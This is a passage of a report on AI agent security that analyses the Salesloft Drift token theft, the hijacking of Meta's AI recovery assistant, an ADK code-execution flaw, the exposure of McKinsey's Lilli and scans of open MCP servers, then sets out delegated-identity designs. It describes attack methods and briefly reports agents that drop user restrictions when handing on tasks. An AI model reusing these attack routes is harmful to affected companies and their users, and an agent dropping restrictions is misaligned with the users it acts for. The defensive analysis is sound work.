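Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate and posted the main findings on its *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They also explored the systems behind Drift and, to a limited extent, Salesloft's main application. They then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

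According to Mandiant's closing summary, the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September. Mandiant says the attackers searched for secrets using Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, the same type of static credential that Google had given its sorting agent. The attackers also copied secrets stored in the settings of Salesloft's programs.

*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security firm SpecterOps, explains that Salesloft kept the secrets for deploying its software in GitHub, so attackers who broke into its GitHub account could also get into its AWS environment. This fits Mandiant's findings, but Salesloft has not said which secret opened the AWS environment or how the attackers first got into GitHub. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company had also not explained why it stored the tokens in the AWS environment. Drift's servers needed the tokens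 to do their work, so it is more useful to ask what else protected them there, but Salesloft's notices don't cover this.

### What a stolen token permits

The tokens followed OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another without knowing anyone's password. An administrator logs in to Salesforce once and approves the connection to Drift. Salesforce then issues an access token, which Drift sends with every request, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The administrator completes any second-factor check at login and doesn't repeat it for each request. Access tokens that expire within minutes give a thief less time, unless the thief also took the refresh token.

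Salesforce checks that an ordinary token of this kind is valid and that its permissions cover the request, and a copy passes both checks. The activity then appears in the logs under the account that Drift normally uses. It does not look suspicious by itself, since a connected chat agent is supposed to send automated requests at all hours.

The attackers used stolen Drift tokens, but their connections could still be distinguished from genuine Drift traffic. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of IP addresses. The attackers connected from other addresses, some of them belonging to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Some of their software connected under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher".

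Okta, which sells login and identity services, also used Drift. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) describes how the attackers tried a stolen token on the company's Salesforce instance. The attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the company found a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range. According to CyberScoop, few companies set such limits because the work is manual and needs information from every supplier. Okta adds that many cloud services don't offer the option.

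Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that requested it. The program must prove that it holds a private cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Okta sells products that support this method, and its article does not discuss the risk that an attacker steals the key too. The attackers were inside the environment where Drift kept its tokens, so they could have taken the private key as well if Drift had kept it there. Checking the addresses that requests come from would also not stop an attacker who sent them from Drift's own servers.

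### What the attackers took

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the account by Google's threat intelligence group. Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers exported large volumes of data from many Salesforce instances, including support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. Google believes they mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

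Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, reconstructed the theft of its own data almost minute by minute. The attackers logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce instance on the evening of 12 August and listed the kinds of data it held. Over the next two days they counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. They returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next day they switched to a new address and copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare was able to work out what had happened from other logs.

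Cloudflare would have had more than four days to stop the export if the first login from an unknown address had triggered an alarm. An alarm triggered by the export itself would probably have come too late.

Cloudflare does not ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but they sometimes paste in logs or keys. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. A theft from one company's support system can therefore endanger that company's customers too, even if they do not use Drift.

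Other companies lost less. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but the separate Drift Email connection had exposed one mailbox. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a running list of company statements, includes Fastly, which reported losing limited support-case data and customer contact details. Workday said the attackers had not obtained external files, contracts or attachments, and that it was checking its cases for credentials.

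The number of affected organisations is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of these may have lost nothing, as Okta's experience suggests. By the following month, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News (2025), but others may have been affected without saying so. Elastic received no notification and found its exposed mailbox through its own investigation.

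### How access ended

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the attackers copied its support cases.

Salesloft at first said, incorrectly, that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

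Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other software with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, except for some connections, which were to be restored later. Revoking Drift's access could not recover the copied data, so any password or key in a stolen support case stayed usable until its owner changed it.

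### Agent hijacking or supply-chain theft?

Cloudflare calls the incident a supply-chain attack, meaning the attackers reached their victims through a supplier. SpecterOps takes a similar view. Customers saw Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, but connecting it made their records depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud. The language model played no part in this, and the method did not depend on Drift being a chat agent. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025, attackers compromised Gainsight, another business application, and used its tokens in the same way against an undisclosed number of Salesforce customers.

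Whether Drift is an AI agent is debatable. In its notices, Salesloft calls Drift a chatbot and an application, and uses the term "AI Agents" for other products, such as one that researches customer accounts. But the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent."

One can still reasonably argue that the incident was agent hijacking. The attackers acted with exactly the rights that customers had given Drift, and Salesforce could not distinguish them from Drift by the token alone. For a company whose support cases were stolen, it hardly matters whether the agent copied them on an attacker's instructions or the attacker copied them directly. Agents also tend to have many connections, because each one makes them more useful. Drift could connect to Salesforce, Slack and Google Workspace, among other services, so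 a single store of tokens gave access to several systems at many companies.

"Supply-chain theft" describes this incident more accurately than "agent hijacking", because the attackers did not act through the Drift agent. The distinction affects the choice of defence, since neither an injection filter nor supervised mode would have detected requests sent straight to Salesforce with the stolen tokens.

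Least privilege limits what attackers can take, whether they steal a chat agent's token or trick the agent itself. An agent that answers website visitors may need to look up a customer or open a case, but it rarely needs to export the text of every case. If Drift's token had carried narrower rights, the thieves would have had less to take. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside applications only the access they require.

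### Criminal takeovers of an organisation's own agent

Researchers found the ServiceNow and Google flaws, and neither company has reported criminal use of them. As of October 2026, the best-documented case of criminals hijacking an organisation's own agent is the series of Instagram account takeovers in spring 2026. Unlike Drift, Meta's support assistant carried out the harmful step itself.

The attackers wanted money as well as attention. According to The Decoder, they resold short, sought-after usernames on the messaging service Telegram, and two of the stolen names were reportedly worth more than $1 million together. They used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account's owner. When Meta asked for a video selfie, they reportedly generated one from the victim's public photos.

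In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, Meta confirmed that outsiders had exploited a vulnerability in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery system. The figure of 20,225 comes from Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*.

The filings also support PointGuard AI's explanation, that the attackers benefited from a missing check, over The Decoder's earlier one, that they tricked the model. Devitt (2026), in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, quotes Meta's lawyer Amber Hannah, who wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug. The Decoder reports that the bug let attackers send reset links to unverified addresses. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, but admitting to a missing check on email addresses also reflects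 badly on the company. The criminals still took over the agent, since it used Meta's rights on their behalf.

Meta says that the true number of breached accounts could be lower than the 20,225 it counted, because some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the real owners. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor login, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and which an attacker had probably entered. Some reports nonetheless treat the count as a minimum, including the newsletter this week in security, which saw the breach notice and writes of "at least" 20,225 accounts.

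On the other hand, the count would be too low if the attackers also got into accounts with two-factor login. The Decoder initially reported that they had bypassed it, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites security researchers who said the same. Meta's counting method implies that two-factor login protected an account, but neither report provides an independent test of whether it did.

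Criminals are also preparing attacks that do target the model. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. This is evidence of intent but not of a successful takeover, though successful ones may be hard to find. The Instagram takeovers became public partly because strange images appeared on famous accounts and the owners of other accounts could no longer log in. Someone who quietly used a company's internal agent to read its records would not cause such visible problems.

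## Why prototype agents reach production without identity and access controls

Developers can build an agent more easily with shortcuts such as a shared secret, a bot account with a long-lived token or a tool that can write to any table. These shortcuts become dangerous if nobody has replaced them by the time outsiders can reach the agent. If the help-desk agent began as one developer's experiment, it could be resetting passwords for the whole company a few months later without anyone having decided that it was ready.

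Scans and audits show which controls are missing from running systems, but little about why. The evidence on why comes mainly from product documentation, which shows what was easiest for a developer to do, and from surveys of companies.

### From a developer's key to real users

A prototype agent starts on a developer's laptop, using the developer's own key to the account directory. The agent therefore has no identity of its own and acts under the developer's name, with all the developer's rights. The developer does this to save time, because the key already works and a separate account might require a request to another team. This does little harm while the agent uses only test data. But the same code and key also work on a production server, so nothing forces the developer to replace the key when the agent moves there. Once colleagues depend on the agent, everyone has a reason to keep the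 key, because cancelling it would break the agent.

On a server, the agent usually runs under a service account, which the cloud provider may supply by default. *Deploy to Cloud Run*, Google's guide to hosting ADK agents, uses the project's default account in its examples. It tells the developer to give this account permission to build software, which the deployment command needs, and to read the secret that holds the agent's API key. The sample agent only names the capitals of countries, so if it runs under the same account, it has permission to build software that it never uses. If other programs in the project also use the account, the account will have the permissions they need as well.

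Prototype agents lack least privilege mostly because it isn't the default. Setting it up can take little work, as Google's tutorial *How to deploy a gradio frontend app* shows. Four commands create one account for the agent and another for its website, then give the first account access to Google's AI models and the second permission to call the agent. The commands for a real help-desk agent would be just as short, but someone would first have to work out which directory rights the agent needs. A developer who is still changing the agent every day has good reason to postpone that.

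Next, the developer wants colleagues to try the agent, and perhaps the payroll provider to test its connection. The agent needs an address they can reach, and the developer may set this up without authentication. Google's recommended deployment command prompts the developer to choose whether to accept requests without a login, and the default is no. The same guide describes a manual method whose sample command makes the service public, with a note below it about removing that option for private services. In the tutorial, the developer deploys the agent with public access, tries it in a browser and only then restricts access. A developer who stops once the agent responds leaves it open to the public.

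Login systems built for people make it more tempting to leave an agent's address open. A colleague can sign in on a web page and enter a code from a phone, but a partner's agent or a scheduled job cannot. In Google's tutorial, the website has to obtain a token that proves its identity and attach it to every request. That takes a few lines of code when both programs run in Google's cloud. If a partner, such as a payroll provider, uses another cloud, the two companies also have to agree on whose tokens the agent will accept. Developers can avoid that discussion by opening the address for a week of testing or sending the partner a fixed key.

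MCP servers, which give agents their tools, have a similar problem. *It's 2 AM*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, points out that the MCP specification makes authorization optional, so developers can easily skip it when they turn a demonstration into a real service. Many of these servers were originally meant for use on one computer, where only local programs could connect. Cruz also mentions people who build software with a coding assistant and do not realise it has opened their server to the internet. These explanations are plausible and come from someone who studies such servers, but his scan collected no explanations from the owners.

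A prototype agent may gain users so gradually that it never has a launch, when someone would check it. One department starts sending it tickets, then another does. The agent should now check what each requester is allowed to do, but the developer wrote it for a single trusted user. Unclear ownership can keep this from being fixed. The developer may still consider the agent an experiment while the departments assume that IT maintains it, and the security team may not know it exists. When people stop using the agent, nobody is responsible for removing its access.

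### The flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit

A flaw in ADK itself shows how part of a development tool can reach production without anyone choosing to put it there. NVD's *CVE-2026-4810 Detail* (2026), published on 13 April in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a stranger could run code on a server hosting an ADK agent without logging in. OSV lists the same flaw as PYSEC-2026-344. Google reported it, rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and classified it as missing authentication for a critical function.

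The flaw is almost certainly in ADK's builder, although the official description does not name the function. The NVD entry links to ADK's list of changes for 26 March, and a release note from the same day, reproduced in NewReleases' *github google/adk-python v2.0.0a2* (2026), mentions a restriction on the "builder endpoints". An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts one kind of request. In a proposed change to the toolkit's documentation, Google explains that the restriction prevents unauthorised file writes in production. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32287* (2026) says more cautiously that the flaw "may involve" the builder's save function.

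The builder endpoints serve the Visual Builder, a drag-and-drop editor for designing agents. It is part of ADK Web, a browser interface that, according to Google's *Use the Web Interface*, is for development and debugging only. To save a design, the editor sends a file to the ADK server, which writes it to the project's directory. By default, ADK Web accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the lack of a login is understandable in that setup.

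The same server software also handles requests to finished agents. Google's standard deployment leaves out the browser interface, but before the fix the server still enabled the builder endpoints. A developer who followed Google's advice and left out the development interface could therefore still have its file-writing function on a production server. As with ServiceNow's undeployed agents, an administrator could reasonably but mistakenly believe that the function was out of reach.

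The official description does not explain how an attacker could go from writing a file to running code, but other changes in the March release suggest how it worked. Google added checks to stop the server from importing arbitrary code modules, and it limited the builder's uploads to one type of configuration file. Before these changes, an attacker could probably store a script in the agent's directory and make the server load it.

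Google told customers to redeploy their agents because each deployed agent includes its own copy of the ADK server. When a developer deploys an agent to Cloud Run, the upload contains the agent's code, its dependencies and the version of the server it uses. Installing a newer ADK on the developer's laptop does not update that copy. ServiceNow could repair most of its hosted customers' instances itself, but ADK customers have to find and redeploy every agent themselves. An agent keeps the flaw if its developer has left and nobody else remembers it.

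The public records could also mislead an administrator. NVD labels the flaw "Exclusively Hosted Service", which normally means customers have nothing to install. The official description lists version 1.28.1 as both affected and repaired. Positive Technologies gives 1.28.0 as the last affected version, which makes more sense. Google restricted the builder endpoints in 1.27.4 but names 1.28.1 as the repaired version, so administrators should not stop at 1.27.4.

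The number of agents at risk is unknown. On Cloud Run, the default login would have blocked strangers before they reached the server. On Google Kubernetes Engine, another hosting service, ADK made agents public by default until Google changed this in the March release. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and gives an automated estimate of a 2.3 per cent chance of exploitation in the following month.

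Google also told developers to update ADK Web on their own computers, without explaining the danger. Their set-up may have differed from the default, because the instructions in Google's *adk-web* repository start the server so that other computers on the network can connect to it. Even a server that accepts only local connections may be unsafe, because the developer's browser runs on the same computer. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Microsoft found such a weakness in AutoGen Studio, a tool for trying out agents. It allowed a malicious web page to reach a service on the same computer and start programs.

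OSV's *CVE-2026-79707* (2026) describes a flaw in the builder that let a stranger read any file on the server, which might include the agent's keys. The flaw affected versions 1.9.0 to 1.21.0. The record, which appeared only in September, links the fix to a January 2026 release. That release did not fix the wider flaw, which remained until March.

### What the ADK update leaves open

The March update turns off the builder endpoints unless the browser interface is on, but it does not require a login for the builder. The manual example in Google's Cloud Run guide turns the interface on, and its sample command allows public access. A developer who copied both would apparently put the builder back on a public address, although it would now accept only configuration files. This conclusion is based on Google's documents, not a test.

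The rest of the ADK server still has no built-in login. Google's *ADK CLI documentation* warns of this and tells developers to add authentication and authorization before they open the server to the public or to several users. An outsider who reaches an unprotected server can no longer run code through this flaw but can still give the agent tasks, which the agent carries out with its own permissions. ADK also lets other programs start an agent through a trigger, and it verifies a signed token first only if the developer turns that check on.

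An extortion attack shows the risk of leaving such a server without updates. The security firm Sysdig documented it in late June 2026, according to O'Reilly. The attacker got in through Langflow, a tool for building agents, using a flaw that let anyone run code without logging in. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, more than a year earlier, and CISA had listed it as exploited a month after the fix, but the server's owner never installed the update. The attacker collected keys for AI services and cloud accounts, moved on to other servers and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. Sysdig's main interest was that an AI agent had carried out most of the attack.

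### McKinsey's Lilli

Large production systems can also lack logins. McKinsey, a management consultancy, has an internal AI platform called Lilli that searches the firm's documents and answers employees' questions. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed its own AI agent at the firm without giving it a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent could read and write to Lilli's production database within two hours.

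McKinsey had left the platform's technical documentation public. It listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 stored employees' searches, and CodeWall found that anyone sending it a request could insert database commands, a decades-old flaw called SQL injection. Requiring a login on that endpoint would have kept outsiders out, though an employee could still have exploited the flaw.

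McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability and that McKinsey fixed it within hours. It adds that the company's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without permission had accessed client data. The statement does not mention missing login requirements, write access or any of CodeWall's numbers.

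CodeWall claims that the database held 46.5 million chat messages, details of 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It says that anyone could have read these records, but that its testers accessed only what they needed as proof. McKinsey's denial concerns only client data, so both accounts can be true if CodeWall counted records without reading many of them. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact requests, so outsiders cannot check the technical details.

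D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo sells security testing for AI, describes the case as an ordinary software failure that reached an AI system. That fits the published facts, because nobody tricked Lilli's model. The possible consequences were still specific to AI because, according to CodeWall, the same database stored the standing instructions that determine how Lilli answers. Someone who could write to it might have changed the advice that consultants received, or instructed Lilli to put confidential material into its answers. CodeWall does not report changing any instructions.

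Lilli had been running for more than two years, and CodeWall writes that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing. Most endpoints required a login, so McKinsey had a login system but failed to apply it to the other 22. A shared gateway that rejects requests without a login, unless someone has approved an exception, would have covered those endpoints too. Neither company explains why they were open. CodeWall's timeline mentions that McKinsey took a development environment offline on 2 March, but this does not prove that the endpoints were left over from a prototype.

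### Internet scans

Censys, which scans the internet for reachable systems, has tried to measure how common open agent tools are. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April. The scanner connected to each service as an agent would and requested a list of its tools, data and prepared prompts, without running any of the tools.

Censys found 1,056 services that appeared to offer direct access to databases and 687 that appeared to control a computer, including about 90 with tools named for running commands. It sorted the services by searching for typical words in their tool names, so the categories show only what each service advertised. Some tools might have required a login or given access to nothing valuable. One group of servers seemed to offer a company's production settings and keys, but Censys thinks it was probably a trap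 for attackers or a test with invented data.

An MCP server supplies tools to agents but is not itself an agent, so someone who calls it directly bypasses the agent and its model. This may harm the owner just as much, because the server often holds the credential for the system behind it. But many of the servers Censys counted do not belong to any internal agent. They included 388 services for news and 411 for financial markets, which may be public on purpose. The groups closest to a company's internal work were much smaller, with 166 services for business software such as Jira and Salesforce, 56 for personnel and recruitment, and 27 for support tickets.

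The services also have fewer owners than their number suggests. One address hosted 177 of them, and about 43 per cent of all services had exactly the same tools as at least one other. Censys had recorded more than 21,000 MCP servers by 6 May, but it had only begun collecting on 24 April, so the increase probably includes existing servers that its scanner had newly found as well as new ones.

An earlier scan by Cruz found roughly 1,000 MCP servers that listed their tools without requiring authorization. He selected likely candidates, for example by looking for "mcp" in their names, and tested three common addresses on each, so the difference between his figure and Censys's does not measure growth. Both scans miss servers inside company networks, which Cruz considers risky too because an attacker who has already broken in could use them.

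### The Arrakis audit of unused agents

Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security, a firm that protects AI agents, audited thousands of its customers' production agents over 12 weeks. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days.

A 60-day threshold would count an agent that prepares a quarterly report as unused for part of every quarter. Infrequent use is less likely to explain why 44 per cent of the agents had not run in 180 days. These agents still held their credentials and connections, as the unused agents on a ServiceNow instance would have when BodySnatcher made them reachable.

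Across the audit, 22.9 per cent of agents had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning a way to start the agent without proof of who is asking. Anyone who knew the web address could start some of these agents. Others accepted requests from addresses they should have refused, or accepted an old request a second time. Reusing an old request is a less serious weakness than an open web address, because the attacker must first obtain a genuine request. The report does not give the number of agents with each weakness.

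Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending an unsigned request. If this share and the 76 per cent refer to the same set of agents, roughly 19 per cent of all enabled agents were unused and could be started by outsiders. Most of the unsecured triggers would then belong to unused agents. An outsider who can start an agent cannot necessarily choose what it does. An agent that only sends a weekly summary may just send an extra one, but an agent that reads the incoming request could also receive instructions planted in it.

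Arrakis also found that 19 per cent of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings. Seventy per cent had a connection that Arrakis considered sensitive, a broad category that includes marketing platforms and AI services as well as cloud storage. Overall, 82 per cent had at least one problem from Arrakis's list. That total depends heavily on what Arrakis chose to list, and because it sells protection, it has a reason to make the list long.

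Arrakis's customers are not a random sample of companies. They may have bought its product because they already knew their agents were poorly managed, which would make the figures too high for companies in general. They may also be unusually careful, since most companies have probably never had their agents audited, in which case the figures would be too low. Help Net Security gives neither the exact number of agents nor the number of customers, so a few companies with many abandoned agents could account for much of the result.

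Tal Baron, the head of Arrakis, blames the unused agents on a lack of owners. In comments published by Help Net Security, he said that in most companies no one is responsible for an agent, so its access stays in place after people stop using it. This is plausible, but the reported findings don't include how many agents had a named owner. Comparing agents with and without named owners would show whether ownership makes a difference.

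### Surveys and the reasons companies give

Security companies have also surveyed organisations about their access controls. O'Reilly collects several of these surveys but gives a sample size only for CyberArk's and does not reproduce the questions.

| Survey | Result | Respondents | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk, January 2026 | 1% have fully introduced privileged access that people or programs receive only when they need it, and 91% keep at least half of their privileged access always on | 500 US security practitioners | Privileged access in general |
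| Netwrix, 2026 | 76% do not fully govern or monitor nonhuman identities | Organisations, number not given | Accounts and keys of programs, including AI agents |
| Saviynt | 75% have found unapproved AI tools in production | Heads of information security, number not given | AI tools in general |
| Delinea, 2026 | 74% say that constant access is necessary to keep systems running, and 59% say they lack workable alternatives | Organisations, number not given | Programs and AI agents |

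The first three surveys concern missing controls. CyberArk's result also covers human administrators' access, so it describes the environment that agents enter. A company that gives its administrators permanent rights will probably give them to its agents too, but the survey does not establish this. Netwrix's figure depends on the word "fully", because a company that monitors nearly all its accounts would be grouped with one that monitors none. Saviynt's respondents had found unapproved tools at least once, but this doesn't show how many they had or whether any could act in company systems.

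Only Delinea's survey addresses why prototype agents reach production without these controls. An agent that runs overnight cannot wait for an administrator to approve its access, and an expired key can stop a process that customers depend on. An owner who fears an interruption more than a theft could see a key that never expires as a sensible choice. The survey found that 34 per cent of organisations use long-lived credentials and 16 per cent grant access only when needed.

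These answers may be biased. Respondents who have left old access in place may prefer to describe it as necessary, and all four companies sell products that manage identities or access. The claim that no alternatives exist is too broad for new agents, since Google's tutorial shows a program obtaining a token for each session's requests without a person present. The claim is more convincing for older business systems that accept only a fixed password or key.

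Google changed the Kubernetes default in March 2026, so researchers could better test why agents are open by comparing the share of ADK agents that are public before and after the change, grouped by when developers deployed them. A sharp fall among the newer agents would suggest that many developers had accepted the default. If the share stayed about the same, speed, missing owners or the difficulty of connecting partners would be more likely explanations.

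## Giving each agent its own identity and limited, delegated rights

When a prototype agent runs on its developer's key, the systems it calls cannot identify which agent is calling, for whom or for what task. Proposals for agent identity add this information in stages. The company first gives the agent its own account and a way to prove that it holds the account, then replaces long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, and finally issues tokens that name both the agent and the person it is working for.

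### An account for each agent, and proof of it

The easiest place to register an agent is the login service the company already uses for its employees. AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, connects to services such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID. When an administrator adds an agent, AGNTCY's software creates a separate account there with its own credentials. The company can then switch off the help-desk agent without breaking the purchasing agent, and can tell from the logs which of the two changed a record. A separate account does not by itself limit what an agent can do, as the trusted collaborator account of Google's sorting agent showed.

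An agent that proves its identity with a password or API key has to send that secret to the service, where it can leak. An agent with a certificate avoids this risk by signing data with a private key that it never sends. The certificate links the matching public key to the agent's name.

To issue a signed token, the login service writes a short statement with the agent's name, its permissions and an expiry time, then signs it. The receiving service can detect any change to the token, but it would accept an exact copy from a thief. After the Drift theft, Okta recommended tying each token to its holder, and *Delegation Without Trust* names two standards for doing so, mutual TLS and DPoP.

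Giving each agent its own identity is harder when agents work with partners, because someone currently has to register each agent with each partner's login service, exchange a secret and look after it. Five agents that each work with 20 partners need 100 registrations. Under a proposed standard called Client ID Metadata Documents, the agent uses a web address as its name, and the partner fetches the agent's public key from there. MCP's authorization rules of July 2026 recommend this method where no earlier registration exists. AGNTCY adds an "Agent Badge", a signed credential that can contain the agent's A2A card and that a partner can verify without any previous relationship. Like a signed agent card, the badge does not show that the publisher is honest.

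### How long a stolen credential works

A 90-day key lasts 25,920 times as long as a five-minute token. If a theft is equally likely at any point in a credential's life, the thief has an average of two and a half minutes to use the token, or 45 days to use the key. The company can cancel the key sooner, but only if someone notices the theft.

A token that expires after five minutes can last long enough for a theft. The thieves with Drift's tokens copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. But they first spent days looking around, and a single five-minute token would have expired during that time.

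This calculation applies to a single stolen token. A thief who controls the server where the agent collects its tokens can take a new one every five minutes. The thief's access then lasts as long as they can reach that server, or as long as the longest-lived secret found there remains valid. Short token lifetimes therefore help most when a token leaks through a log or a message.

### From Ana to agent A to agent B

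Suppose Ana has a new surname and wants an email address to match. She asks the help-desk agent (agent A), which cannot change mail settings itself, so it calls the company's mailbox agent (agent B).

If both agents use one shared service account, the mail server cannot tell which of them sent a command, or for whom.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to swap one token for another that can carry this information. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how the resulting token names the user and the agent in separate fields. Applied to Ana's request, the exchange runs as follows:

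1. Ana signs in, and the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the help-desk agent a token that names her.
2. The help-desk agent sends this token back to the authorization server with proof of its own identity and asks for a token it can use with the mailbox agent.
3. The server issues a new token with Ana in the "sub" (subject) field and the help-desk agent in the "act" (actor) field.
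4. The mailbox agent exchanges that token for one that the mail server accepts. Ana is still the subject, the mailbox agent is now the actor, and a nested field records the help-desk agent as the previous actor.
5. The mail server checks whether Ana may change this address and whether the mailbox agent may do so for her.

| | Shared service account | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| What the mail server can check | The rights of the shared account | The rights of Ana and of the mailbox agent |
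| What the log shows | The shared account changed an address | The mailbox agent changed it for Ana, after a request from the help-desk agent |
| How to stop one agent | Change the shared credential in every program that uses it | Disable that agent's account and let its last tokens expire |
| What a stranger's emailed request can do | Use the full rights of the account | Nothing as Ana, because the stranger has no token from her |
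| What the company has to run | One account | An authorization server that every agent can reach, and services that check both names |

Token exchange needs a signed-in user. An overnight job may not have one, so the company has to give the job its own account with narrow rights. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Ana, so a company can use token exchange and still have logs that show Ana doing everything herself.

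Token exchange can record the original chain by nesting the actor fields, as *HDP* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) both explain. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol for agents, goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no such record. But nesting is optional, and the standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the mail server cannot rely on them to decide whether to allow a change. *HDP* also notes that every exchange needs an online authorization server. Its own design keeps the whole history in one token that a service can verify offline.

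*Bounded Agents* stresses that recording the delegation chain does not reduce anyone's rights. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a program can request and receive a token with more rights than an earlier agent in the chain held. The paper proposes that the system refuse any delegation that adds rights to the previous set. Macaroons and Biscuits, two types of token, enforce a similar rule by design, because any holder can add a restriction but nobody can widen the rights. Surapani and colleagues find the same idea in several early proposals for agents, but caution that these proposals depend on a shared vocabulary for rights and on tool servers agreeing to adopt them.

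### Calculating the effective rights

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a task grant gives an agent part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's own policy. This leads to a simple calculation. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A the set the agent may take and T the set the task allows, then:

effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ T

The agent may do only what appears in all three sets. For the mailbox agent working on Ana's request, the calculation looks like this:

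| Action | Ana (U) | Mailbox agent (A) | Task (T) | Effective right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's directory entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change Ana's email address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward Ana's mail outside the company | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change the finance director's email address | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read Ana's payslip | Yes | No | No | No |

Without the task limit, the agent could also forward Ana's mail to an outside address, because Ana is allowed to do so and the agent needs that right for other requests. An attacker would probably want this ability most.

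The task column alone would give the same answer here, but the other two matter when T is wrong. If a planted instruction led the help-desk agent to include changing the finance director's address in the task, T would allow the change, but it would still be blocked because Ana has no right to make it. If Ana were an administrator, the change would go through. T must therefore come from a source that an attacker cannot write to. For this, *DelegateGuard* uses a trusted component that turns the user's authorization into a grant with a purpose, permitted operations and destinations, and a maximum number of further delegations.

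ServiceNow's role masking limits an agent to the rights that both the user and the agent have (U ∩ A), but it doesn't limit those rights further for each task. In AppOmni's ticket test, allowing the agents only to read and categorise INC0000002 would have prevented the leak, because they could not have opened INC0000001 even when acting for an administrator.

The overlap is harder to calculate with a chain of agents. The help-desk agent has no right to change mail settings, so if its rights also counted toward the overlap, the mailbox agent couldn't change them either and Ana's legitimate request would fail. The company has to separate the right to do something from the right to delegate it. For example, the help-desk agent could hold a token that only the mailbox agent accepts, so it can forward Ana's request but cannot command the mail server. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes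 "meta-permissions" that govern which rights an agent may grant to others, and would let an agent pass on only the rights the subtask requires.

*EAIR* (2026) uses a similar arrangement as a test. An employee's assistant can look up only public directory entries, so it must ask a specialist agent that can read full personnel, finance or security records. The employee asks a harmless planning question and never requests private data. Each record contains marker texts that reveal a leak. The test varies, among other things, whether the specialist receives the employee's identity and rights. Without them, the specialist has no sound basis for deciding which parts of the record to return.

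Passing the limits on only in the message text is unsafe. *MasDrift* (2026) describes how agents keep the goal of a task at each hand-over but weaken and then drop the user's restrictions, even with no attacker involved. A restriction in a token that the mail server checks still applies if an agent leaves it out when summarising the request.

### Task-based access control for A2A

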